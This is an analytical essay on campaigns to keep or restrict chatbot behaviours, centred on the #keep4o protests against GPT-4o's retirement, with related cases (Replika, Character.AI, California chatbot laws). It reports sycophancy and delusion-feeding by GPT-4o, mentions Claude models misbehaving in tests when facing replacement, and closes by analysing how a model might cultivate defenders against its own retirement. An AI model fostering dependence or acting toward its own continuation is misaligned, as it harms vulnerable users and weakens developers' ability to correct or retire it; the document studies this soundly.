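Some critics of GPT-4o thought the protest itself was a reason to retire the model. Terre, whose argument VentureBeat reported in November 2025, said GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it had shaped them into resisting its removal. This could be true of some users, but people also protest when a company discontinues a product that is merely good. Determining which kind of product GPT-4o was therefore requires evidence about what happened to its users, beyond the fact that they protested.

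### The remaining versions in the API

Developers could still use GPT-4o after February because OpenAI offers several dated versions of it through the API and retires them separately. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and ChatGPT announcements.

| What OpenAI shut down | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
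| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API copy of ChatGPT's version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| API version of May 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| API versions of August and November 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

The third row mattered most to the campaign. The API model chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew in 2025. When OpenAI told users in January that there were no API changes "at this time", it had already scheduled that model to end four days after the ChatGPT retirement. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a permanent, dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The newest dated copy is from November 2024, before both GG and HH. Anyone who turned to the API after February 17 was therefore using a related but older model.

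OpenAI said it was ending the May 2024 version and other old models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. By November 2026, that version was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the October 23 shutdown having gone ahead.

In the weeks before that date, campaigners changed their demands. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed on October 7 that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. The proposal left out the training data and methods, which BlueBeba compared to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Unlike the earlier demands, it would spare OpenAI the cost of serving the model. But after a release, OpenAI could no longer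 route a distressed user's message to a safer model or take GPT-4o back if it did more harm than expected.

The last two versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice, which appears to break its promise of at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A developer on OpenAI's forum objected on October 30 to a shutdown "without required notice". On its deprecation page, OpenAI gives no reason for the short notice. Concern about GPT-4o's effects on users is unlikely to be the reason, because the same dates apply to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini.

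### Why the campaign won in August and lost in February

The record fits well with the explanation that OpenAI retired GPT-4o because fewer people were using it. Altman said in August that how long the model stayed would depend on usage, and OpenAI cited usage when it retired the model in January. Low use could also explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, although they had attracted far less controversy. But OpenAI had helped to reduce GPT-4o's use by limiting it to paying users, putting it in a submenu and passing some emotional messages to other models. A company that wants to retire a model can reduce its use in this way and then cite low use as the reason.

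Cancellations probably mattered more in August than in January, mainly as a threat. Altman gave way about a day after GPT-4o was removed, too soon to know how many people would leave. The number could have been large, because GPT-4o had been the default until its removal. By January OpenAI could estimate the most it could lose. If 100,000 people were paying $20 a month and all of them cancelled, it would lose $2 million a month. With 800,000 people, it would lose $16 million a month. These figures are rough, because some people paid more than $20 and many would have stayed. The number who actually cancelled is not public, so nobody can say how much the threat mattered.

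OpenAI's explanation was that its replacements for GPT-4o were ready by 2026. They were clearly less ready in August 2025, when GPT-5 had a broken router on its first day and many people found the model cold. By January 2026, users could choose among several styles and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Campaigners replied that GPT-5.2 was still no substitute, partly because of its extra safeguards. The shift in usage does not show whether the replacements were good enough, since most people use whichever model is the default.

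Lawsuits may help explain why the campaign eventually lost, but they cannot explain its earlier success, because Raine's parents did not sue until after GPT-4o was back. By early February a judge had consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had forced OpenAI to act, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. The Journal's account of the internal meetings is better evidence that harm played a part, but it does not separate concern for users from concern about being sued, and both would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Legal pressure did not work immediately, since in late October Altman was still promising to keep the model.

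OpenAI's continued sale of GPT-4o to developers does not prove that harm was only a pretext. The versions it kept selling dated from 2024, and within days it withdrew the one closest to what ChatGPT users had in 2025. OpenAI may have thought the later personality was the dangerous part, or the withdrawal may have been routine, since the company regularly retires the API copies of its chat models at short notice.

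OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August even though Altman warned of a "severe capacity challenge" for the following week, so serving cost was not decisive. Cost did affect which models came back and who could use them. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on the $200 plan because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. The saving from removing a little-used model may have mattered more in February, but OpenAI has not said how large it was.

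OpenAI's August decision to restore GPT-4o is therefore easier to explain than its February decision to retire it. In August, OpenAI had removed a popular model without warning and had only a faulty replacement to offer, so restoring the old one was a quick way to calm customers. Over the next six months, usage fell, the replacements improved and lawsuits accumulated, all at the same time, so it is unclear from the record how much each contributed to the retirement. On the same day, OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, which had no comparable record of harm. This suggests that OpenAI would eventually have retired GPT-4o even if it had been harmless. Harm probably affected how soon OpenAI retired it and how firmly the company refused to reconsider.

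### How complaints changed the newer models

The campaign failed to keep GPT-4o available but influenced the models that replaced it. By August 12, 2025, Altman had promised to make GPT-5 warmer but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o had been. OpenAI soon updated GPT-5 to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and calling an ordinary question "good" is mild flattery.

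By that autumn, customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly", "quirky" or "candid". OpenAI wrote in its January 2026 announcement that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said had better personalities, helped more with creative work and offered more ways to customize their replies. It also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers, and to continue work on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

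Like the FDA officials who already wanted to approve a drug, OpenAI had its own reasons to make the changes the campaigners wanted. It had promised a choice of default personalities in April 2025, in its first statement about the sycophantic update, months before anyone campaigned to save GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

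These changes reached far more people than the decision to keep or retire GPT-4o did. If a warmer default tone led a model to endorse a bad decision for one more user in 200, that would affect 4 million of the 800 million weekly users, five times the highest estimate of how many people were still choosing GPT-4o each day. But a change of tone is a routine update that few people would notice, let alone organize against.

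Warmth need not have this effect. Outside testers who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 found the newer model better at recognizing mental health problems. After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15 percent of users still showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people based on the same weekly user count.

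OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release. The company had offered the model in January as part of its response to GPT-4o's users, some of whom may have to go through the loss of a model again.

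## Other campaigns for looser or stricter chatbot behavior

### Replika's erotic role-play, 2023

More than two years before OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the San Francisco company Luka restored an old version of its chatbot, Replika, because users missed it. Replika gives each user an AI companion, and paying users could have a romantic relationship and erotic role-play with theirs. In early February 2023, Luka blocked the role-play without warning, and companions that had been affectionate for years began changing the subject. Users protested on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. The protest had no formal leader, but its main demand was that Luka return the companions to how they had been in January.

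In late March, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that users who had joined before February 1, but not newer ones, could switch back to the January version.

Some users had pushed Luka the opposite way, complaining that their Replika made uninvited sexual advances. In early February, Italy's data-protection authority also ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app did not check ages and could give children sexual replies. The order may have influenced the change, since the two came so close together.

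Like the return of the bowel drug alosetron, Luka's compromise gave the old product back to the people with the most to lose and kept it from newcomers. But a sign-up date is a poor safeguard, since a 15-year-old who had joined in January also met the condition. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because its age checks were still inadequate. For adults, the reversal did not clearly make Replika more dangerous. The sudden removal had upset many of them, and there was little evidence on whether the role-play had been harming them.

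### An adult mode for ChatGPT

No single group organized the demand for erotica in ChatGPT, which was part of a wider complaint, common among GPT-4o's defenders, that OpenAI treated adults like children. Altman accepted the complaint in October 2025, writing that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" once it could check ages (quoted in Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, objected that the tech industry had successfully lobbied against her bill on children's use of chatbots less than 24 hours earlier. Altman told critics that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

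OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to resistance from people inside or close to the company. Competing priorities probably mattered too, because OpenAI had already postponed the feature to focus on more urgent work, and it closed its video app, Sora, that same week. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority reported. In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

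Users who wanted an adult mode got a public promise from the chief executive but no change in the product. Asking for evidence before launch is easier to defend here than it was with AIDS drugs, because adults can find erotica elsewhere while they wait, and launching by mistake could expose children to it if the age check takes them for adults.

### The petition for ChatGPT's old voices, 2026

Some campaigns have almost nothing to do with safety. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two of ChatGPT's three voice modes, Standard and Advanced, on December 11. Standard answers after a pause because it uses three models in sequence, which turn speech into text, write a reply and turn the reply into sound. Advanced handles sound directly but waits for the user to finish. The replacement, GPT-Live, listens and talks at the same time. Some users dislike that because they find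 the older mode takes clear turns, doesn't interrupt and gives fuller answers.

The founder of the Reddit community r/ChatGPTStandardVoice, which has more than 1,100 members, started the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). It calls for OpenAI to keep Standard and its nine original voices permanently, alongside the new mode. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live. The rest could still be a lot of people, since OpenAI has said that more than 150 million people use voice features, including dictation, and 1 percent of them would be 1.5 million.

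The petitioners had reason to hope because OpenAI had reversed itself before. According to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), it had planned to remove Standard on September 9, 2025, but dropped the plan a day later after complaints. Turley said then that the mode was special to many people. This time OpenAI had not changed its decision by November 30, when 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了* (2026) still gave December 11 as the end date.

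The petition's instructions to supporters are more relevant to safety than its demand. It asks them not to focus their messages on ChatGPT as a spouse or only companion, on being unable to cope without a particular voice, or on threats of self-harm. It explains that OpenAI worries about emotional reliance, so such messages could turn a discussion about a product feature into one about safety. It asks supporters to write about work, accessibility and subscriptions instead.

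Discouraging people from using self-harm as a bargaining tool is responsible, and every campaign chooses its best arguments. But a company that reads the resulting messages will underestimate how many of the senders depend on the product emotionally. Some of the mode's users do feel that way, including the one quoted in the title of TechRadar's *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me*. OpenAI would learn more from surveying the mode's users than from reading letters that follow a campaign's guidelines.

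### Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models

A company can also preserve a model without keeping it available to the public. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models.

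Anthropic gave the loss to users attached to its models as one reason for this promise, though no single campaign won it. When the company retired Claude 3 Sonnet in the summer of 2025, about 200 people came to a mock funeral in San Francisco. Anthropic also wanted researchers to be able to study old models, thought the models' own interests might matter morally, and had seen some Claude models misbehave in tests when they faced replacement.

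Storing a retired model costs much less than running it, because stored weights need only disk space, while a running model needs expensive chips. Storage also lets a company bring a model back if it later finds that the model was harmless and its replacement worse, and the model can't hurt anyone while it is stored. But storage doesn't help users who want to talk to the model now, and only Anthropic decides whether any of its stored models return. Anthropic went further toward what users wanted when it kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026, but it did not promise to do the same for other models.

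### Bereaved parents and Character.AI

Parents of teenagers who had died ran the most consequential campaign for stricter behavior, mostly through the courts. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often created by other users. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She wanted damages and for the company to stop offering minors a product that she said had drawn her son into a sexual and emotional relationship.

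| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces pop-ups directing users to a suicide-prevention line, reminders that characters aren't real, and changes to its models for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
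| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case go ahead | Continues to defend the case |
| September and October 2025 | More families sue, parents testify in the Senate, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information, and two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chat by November 25 |
| January 2026 | Trials are approaching | Agrees to settle with Garcia and several other families |

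Character.AI made its first changes within days of the lawsuits, before any judge had ruled, so the families deserve most of the credit for the timing. They may deserve less credit for the changes themselves, because a company can't build several safety features in a day and Character.AI had probably been working on some already.

Officials had more influence on the decision to end open-ended chat for minors. The company attributed the decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators, and announced it one day after the two senators introduced their bill. But the officials were largely responding to the families. Garcia had testified in the Senate six weeks earlier. The judge's ruling in May also mattered, because a company that faces a jury and has to hand over its internal emails has more reason to change its product than one that expects to win quickly.

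The limit made Character.AI safer for minors who comply with it, because they can't use the chatbot. Nobody has shown how many minors got around the age check or moved to apps with weaker safeguards. The settlement's terms are private, and by avoiding a trial it may have kept evidence about what the company knew from the public.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI and groups for people harmed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The next month, the company announced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers and introduced controls that let parents limit use and receive alerts when the chatbot detects distress. Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment* observed that these safeguards came only after mounting pressure. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, saying that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's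 rules by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. A judge or jury can test that defense against the full record of his conversations, which the public and most officials have not seen.

Étienne Brisson, a young man from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after ChatGPT convinced someone close to him that it had become conscious. The group collects accounts of chatbots feeding people's delusions, holds support meetings and asks companies for stronger emotional safeguards. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery, became one of its organizers. In November 2025, he and six other plaintiffs sued OpenAI on the same day, four of them over suicides.

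These groups give a voice to people who complain after their delusion has ended and to relatives of those affected, both of whom Hirschman's scheme leaves out. But the groups hear mainly from people who were hurt, so their cases show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

OpenAI did change the behavior that families and support groups complained about. In October 2025 it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and that, in its own tests, its updated model gave unsuitable answers 65 to 80 percent less often in conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide or emotional reliance. Their complaints probably contributed to the improvement, but OpenAI had begun some of the work after its embarrassment over the flattering update in April.

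State attorneys general gave the complaints legal force. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure its business. They consented in October, on conditions that included a safety committee keeping the power to halt a release. In December a bipartisan group of about 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and Luka, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group asked the companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval, and to notify users exposed to harmful replies.

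A support group can't make a company do any of this, but the attorneys general might never have singled out sycophancy if relatives had not described what it did to people. The letter was a request, and particular changes in a model are hard to trace to it.

### Adam's Law in California

Families' influence is easiest to trace in California, where the bills are public. On August 27, 2025, a day after Raine's parents sued, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) sent other legislators a letter that used the case to argue for SB 243, his bill on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 that October but vetoed Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, AB 1064, which bereaved parents had also backed.

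They tried again in 2026, when Maria Raine, a therapist and Adam's mother, went to Sacramento to support two new bills. Wolffe reported her horror that ChatGPT had known of her son's plan and "no alarm bells went off". The bill that passed, SB 1119, which legislators call Adam's Law, addresses that complaint by requiring companies to alert a parent if there is a credible threat that a child is about to self-harm. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

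The law covers only minors. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, it requires companies to do the following:

- They must estimate users' ages and assess the risks of a new companion chatbot before releasing it.
- Time limits and restricted memory are on by default, and only a parent can change them.
- Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against harmful outputs, which include romantic role-play, encouragement to rely on the chatbot, and "excessive praise or flattery".
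- Independent auditors check compliance and report to the state's attorney general.
- Families can sue over some violations.

The rule on flattery turns a complaint about a model's personality into a legal duty. It will be difficult to apply because a court has to decide how much praise is excessive, for example when a 14-year-old shares a poem. But it gives companies a reason to measure sycophancy even when users don't object to it.

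OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, but by then the company supported SB 1119, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, urged Newsom to sign it. Three days before the final vote, legislators had amended the bill to narrow the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had sought a conversation with the governor that week and that it was unclear whether Altman had any part in the changes. OpenAI would not comment on the record, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly. OpenAI's letter of support, OpenAI (2026), has the same date as the amendment. The company may have backed the bill because it had become milder, but it may also have preferred one clear law that its competitors would have to obey.

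### OpenAI's money and the child-safety coalition

OpenAI had tried to shape California's rules earlier that year through a campaign that appeared independent to some of its supporters. After Newsom's veto, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with stricter rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival measure. OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans, according to CalMatters (2026). In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told reporters that Common Sense Media appealed to the company as a partner because of its credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

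Other advocates thought Common Sense Media had given away too much by negotiating alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two groups said the measure covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett, one of the critics, added that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to strengthen the measure if voters passed it. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, defended the deal as a practical way to get most of what he wanted, which was reasonable given that he had just seen a stronger bill vetoed. After Common Sense Media met opponents of the measure in February, the backers put it on hold and turned to the legislature. But in March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, partly because it limited families' ability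 to sue.

The same month, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policies. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but the coalition's emails and website did not mention the company, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarized in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that some groups signed up without realizing they were aligning themselves with OpenAI, and that at least two withdrew when they found out. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading". OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

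The funding was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed with the state in January, describes the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But the director of a small charity who gets an email about protecting children is unlikely to search campaign-finance records before replying. Even people who knew OpenAI was involved could misjudge its role. NBC Bay Area reported that the company was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

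Drug companies funded the flibanserin campaign to loosen a regulator's decision, whereas OpenAI funded a campaign for new rules, which makes its interest harder to see. The policies were fairly uncontroversial, and a company can sincerely want children to be safe. But if legislators believe dozens of parents' groups independently chose a moderate set of rules, they may think stricter rules have little support. Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay, who declined to join the campaign, said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for children.

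There is less evidence that OpenAI captured Common Sense Media. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and tries to enroll all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Less than two months later, Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk and said that it had failed tests in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A group that spoke for OpenAI would be very unlikely to publish such an assessment. Some of the guardrails that OpenAI had promised did not work (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). A company's announcement of the safeguard that campaigners wanted is therefore not enough to show that a campaign succeeded, and someone still has to check whether the chatbot behaves differently.

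## What campaigners say and whom they represent

GPT-4o's defenders campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Because their posts were public, researchers could count their complaints and requests. These counts are good evidence of what campaigners cared about, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4o's users in general, most of whom never posted.

### Complaints in August 2025

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back. The posts came from 381 accounts. Two people read every post and looked for signs of reliance on the model. They found practical dependence, such as needing it for work, in about 13 percent of posts and attachment to it as a companion in about 27 percent. One user wrote of a companion they had named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

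The 13 percent figure overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, under 4 percent, concerned productivity. Most of the others in this group came from people who said the model made them feel respected or understood, which is closer to attachment.

Lai also tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to talk about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases such as "no option" and for words such as "rights" and "consent". Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9 percent of the rest. It appeared in 51.6 percent of the posts with coercive wording such as "forced", but that is only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai treats the result as only suggestive.

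Lai's accuracy figures imply that the program missed most of the posts about loss of choice, flagging about 83 while human readers found about 665. Hundreds of posts in the comparison group therefore complained about lost choice too. Lai meant to keep the word lists separate, but they seem to overlap. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording, and "consent" is an example of rights language, so the overlap could produce part of the link. Comparing the readers' judgments, which Lai has for every post, would be a better test.

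Many campaigners were angry about how OpenAI had made the change, whatever they felt about the model. The readers found complaints about a sudden or forced change in about 45 percent of posts. The share falls to about 23 percent if only explicit complaints about lost choice are counted, which is not far below the share that expressed attachment.

The #keep4o Community (2026), which speaks for the campaign, overstated Lai's results in a press release. It reported the rise to 51.6 percent without mentioning the 31 posts, and claimed that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Everyone in Lai's sample had already posted under the hashtag, so the study can't show what makes people join.

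### Reasons and demands up to March 2026

Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 through March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. There were too many to read, so Wu defined categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the posts defended, sort the posts into them.

Of the posts clear enough to sort, about 40 percent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent cited the model's manner or the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could count under two reasons). The campaign page *Why Keep4o / Timeline* combines several of these reasons, saying that the models helped people through loneliness and creative struggles and that removing GPT-4o violated paying users' right to know and right to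 choose.

Nearly half of the posts made a demand. The most common, in 46 percent of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or otherwise accept responsibility. Another common demand, in 42 percent, was to keep or restore GPT-4o, and 20 percent wanted users to have more control over which model they got. Only 1 percent asked for refunds or similar compensation. OpenAI could have met many of these demands without keeping the model, for example by giving longer notice.

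Of the posts that made a demand, 21 percent asked OpenAI to stop or reverse changes in the model's behavior, the demand that bears most directly on safety. This category includes objections to safety routing, crisis-style replies and safeguards against attachment, but also complaints that the model had become less creative. Wu does not say how many posts wanted a safeguard removed.

Wu has not finished checking the machine's sorting. So far, one person has sorted 200 posts by reason, and Wu has compared the results with the majority choice of five AI models. Agreement was moderate to good for the six main reasons, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement). Wu has not yet reported such a test for the demands, so the percentages for demands are provisional.

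The rules for sorting posts can change the results a lot. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file addressed to OpenAI, for which it also analyzed 61,846 posts from the same eight months, presumably the same collection. Trust was the leading reason there too. But the community counted 2,551 posts citing the lack of an equivalent replacement, while Wu later counted 6,448.

### The campaign's own survey and proposals

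The case file is an advocacy document, and many of its figures come from a survey of 645 people that the campaign calls community-led. Among respondents with disabilities, 65 percent described GPT-4o as a significant or essential aid. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs. That unanimity probably reflects who answered more than it reflects GPT-5.2, because people who found the new model adequate had little reason to fill in the survey.

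In a press release that used an earlier count of 604 respondents, the #keep4o Community compared the improvement users reported in their lives with the effect of antidepressants. But antidepressant trials compare patients on the drug with patients on placebo, while this survey asked users to remember how they had been before they had the model. The survey is more useful for learning what people used GPT-4o for. For example, a company's standard tests could easily miss the needs of an autistic user who rehearses difficult phone calls with it.

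In its case file, the #Keep4o Community proposed that subscribers pay an extra fee for GPT-4o, with daily limits on use, and that OpenAI never modify the model. The fee is a sensible answer to the objection that old models cost money to run. The ban on changes would make the safety problem worse, because OpenAI could not correct the model's tendency to agree with people. The February press release had complained at length about safety routing and also called for a "Safety Waiver".

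Other campaigners asked for GPT-4o's weights. 量子位 reports that in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group requested the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. The coalition cited OpenAI's August 2024 ratings of GPT-4o as a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behavior. Those ratings predate the March 2025 version and do not cover flattery. That version appears to be one of those Altman had called too sycophantic.

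### Signatures, accounts and users

The main petition opened in April 2025 and had 21,900 signatures soon after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* By October 11, it had gained only about 2,000 more, for a total of 23,930, according to 量子位.

Smaller petitions add few signatures. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* attracted 1,196, and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, which opposed routing, attracted 513. A petition for OpenAI to release the weights had 472 by October, and *Save 4o from being deprecated by OpenAI* had 58. Together the four have about 2,200 signatures, probably from fewer people, since a committed supporter could sign them all.

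OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026, which could mean about 100,000 to 800,000 people. The table compares the campaign's size with both figures.

| Sign of support | Number | Relative to 100,000 daily users | Relative to 800,000 daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main petition | 23,930 | 24% | 3% |
| Accounts posting under #keep4o | 6,270 | 6% | 0.8% |
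| Respondents to the campaign's survey | 645 | 0.6% | 0.08% |

These comparisons do not show what share of users signed, because some signers may have stopped using the model long before January or never used it. If the lower estimate is right, the petition was very large for the number of people still using GPT-4o. But it was tiny compared with ChatGPT's total user base, which Platformer put at 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or about 29,000 for every signature.

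OpenAI could reasonably compare the petition's signers with GPT-4o's remaining users when deciding whether enough people wanted the model to justify the cost of running it. But a decision about how warm ChatGPT should be for everyone affects all its users, and the signers were a very small share of them.

Counting posts makes a campaign look larger than counting people does. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each. Lai found that more than half of the accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest, less than 3 percent of the total, wrote 28 percent of the posts. One account wrote 79. OpenAI can therefore infer very little about how many customers it has upset from the #Keep4o Community's estimate that the movement has produced more than a million posts.

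### People missing from the campaign

People whom GPT-4o may have harmed are more likely to appear in court filings, such as the seven lawsuits of November 2025, than under #keep4o. Those who have died can't post, and those who have recovered from a delusion may be too embarrassed to discuss it and have no reason to use a hashtag for keeping the model. Those who are still deluded might sincerely join the campaign and look like satisfied customers.

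Users who were happy with GPT-4o's replacement had nothing to protest. Others left for a competitor and had less reason to keep arguing with OpenAI, although some former subscribers answered the campaign's survey. Only 2 percent of the posts Wu analyzed were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

Because of these gaps, a company can't use a campaign to estimate how much harm a model does. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model heavily, and that it helps 300 of them, harms 50 and makes little difference to the rest. If 30 percent of the people it helps speak up for it, and 2 percent of those it harms speak against it, the company hears from 90 supporters and one critic. If the model harms 200 people instead of 50, the company hears from only three more critics, even though four times as many people are harmed. To detect that increase, the company would have to contact a random sample of users,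 including people who had stopped using the model.

### Whether a model can recruit its own defenders

Every campaign leaves some people out, but a more unusual worry about #keep4o is that GPT-4o may have helped create its own supporters. This could happen even if the model had no goal of surviving. Training rewards replies that users like, and some users become attached to the resulting model and protest when the company tries to retire it. If the company gives in, the model outlasts equally capable ones that users aren't attached to. Over several generations, the models that last would tend to be those that create attachment, whether or not the attachment is good for people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

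A sycophantic model could also contribute more directly to a campaign against its retirement. If a user tells it that OpenAI's decision to retire it is cruel, it is likely to agree and help draft a petition. It might give as much help to someone who wanted it retired, but few such people would confide in it regularly.

There is only thin evidence that campaigners used GPT-4o to write their appeals. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that he had received private messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Another X user replied that the scary thing was that they weren't. Kellogg (2025) reproduces the exchange in *Bluesky Thread*. Roon appears to have judged by style, and people who talk to a chatbot every day may start to write like it. He was also not a neutral observer. That November he wrote, in a post that Wu quotes, "4o is an insufficiently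 aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

Even if roon was right about who wrote the messages, they do not show that GPT-4o changed anyone's mind. People who use ChatGPT for most of their writing will probably use it to complain to OpenAI too. It would be more troubling if the model had brought up the campaign without being prompted. OpenAI could check this by counting in its logs how often GPT-4o mentioned a petition before the user did.

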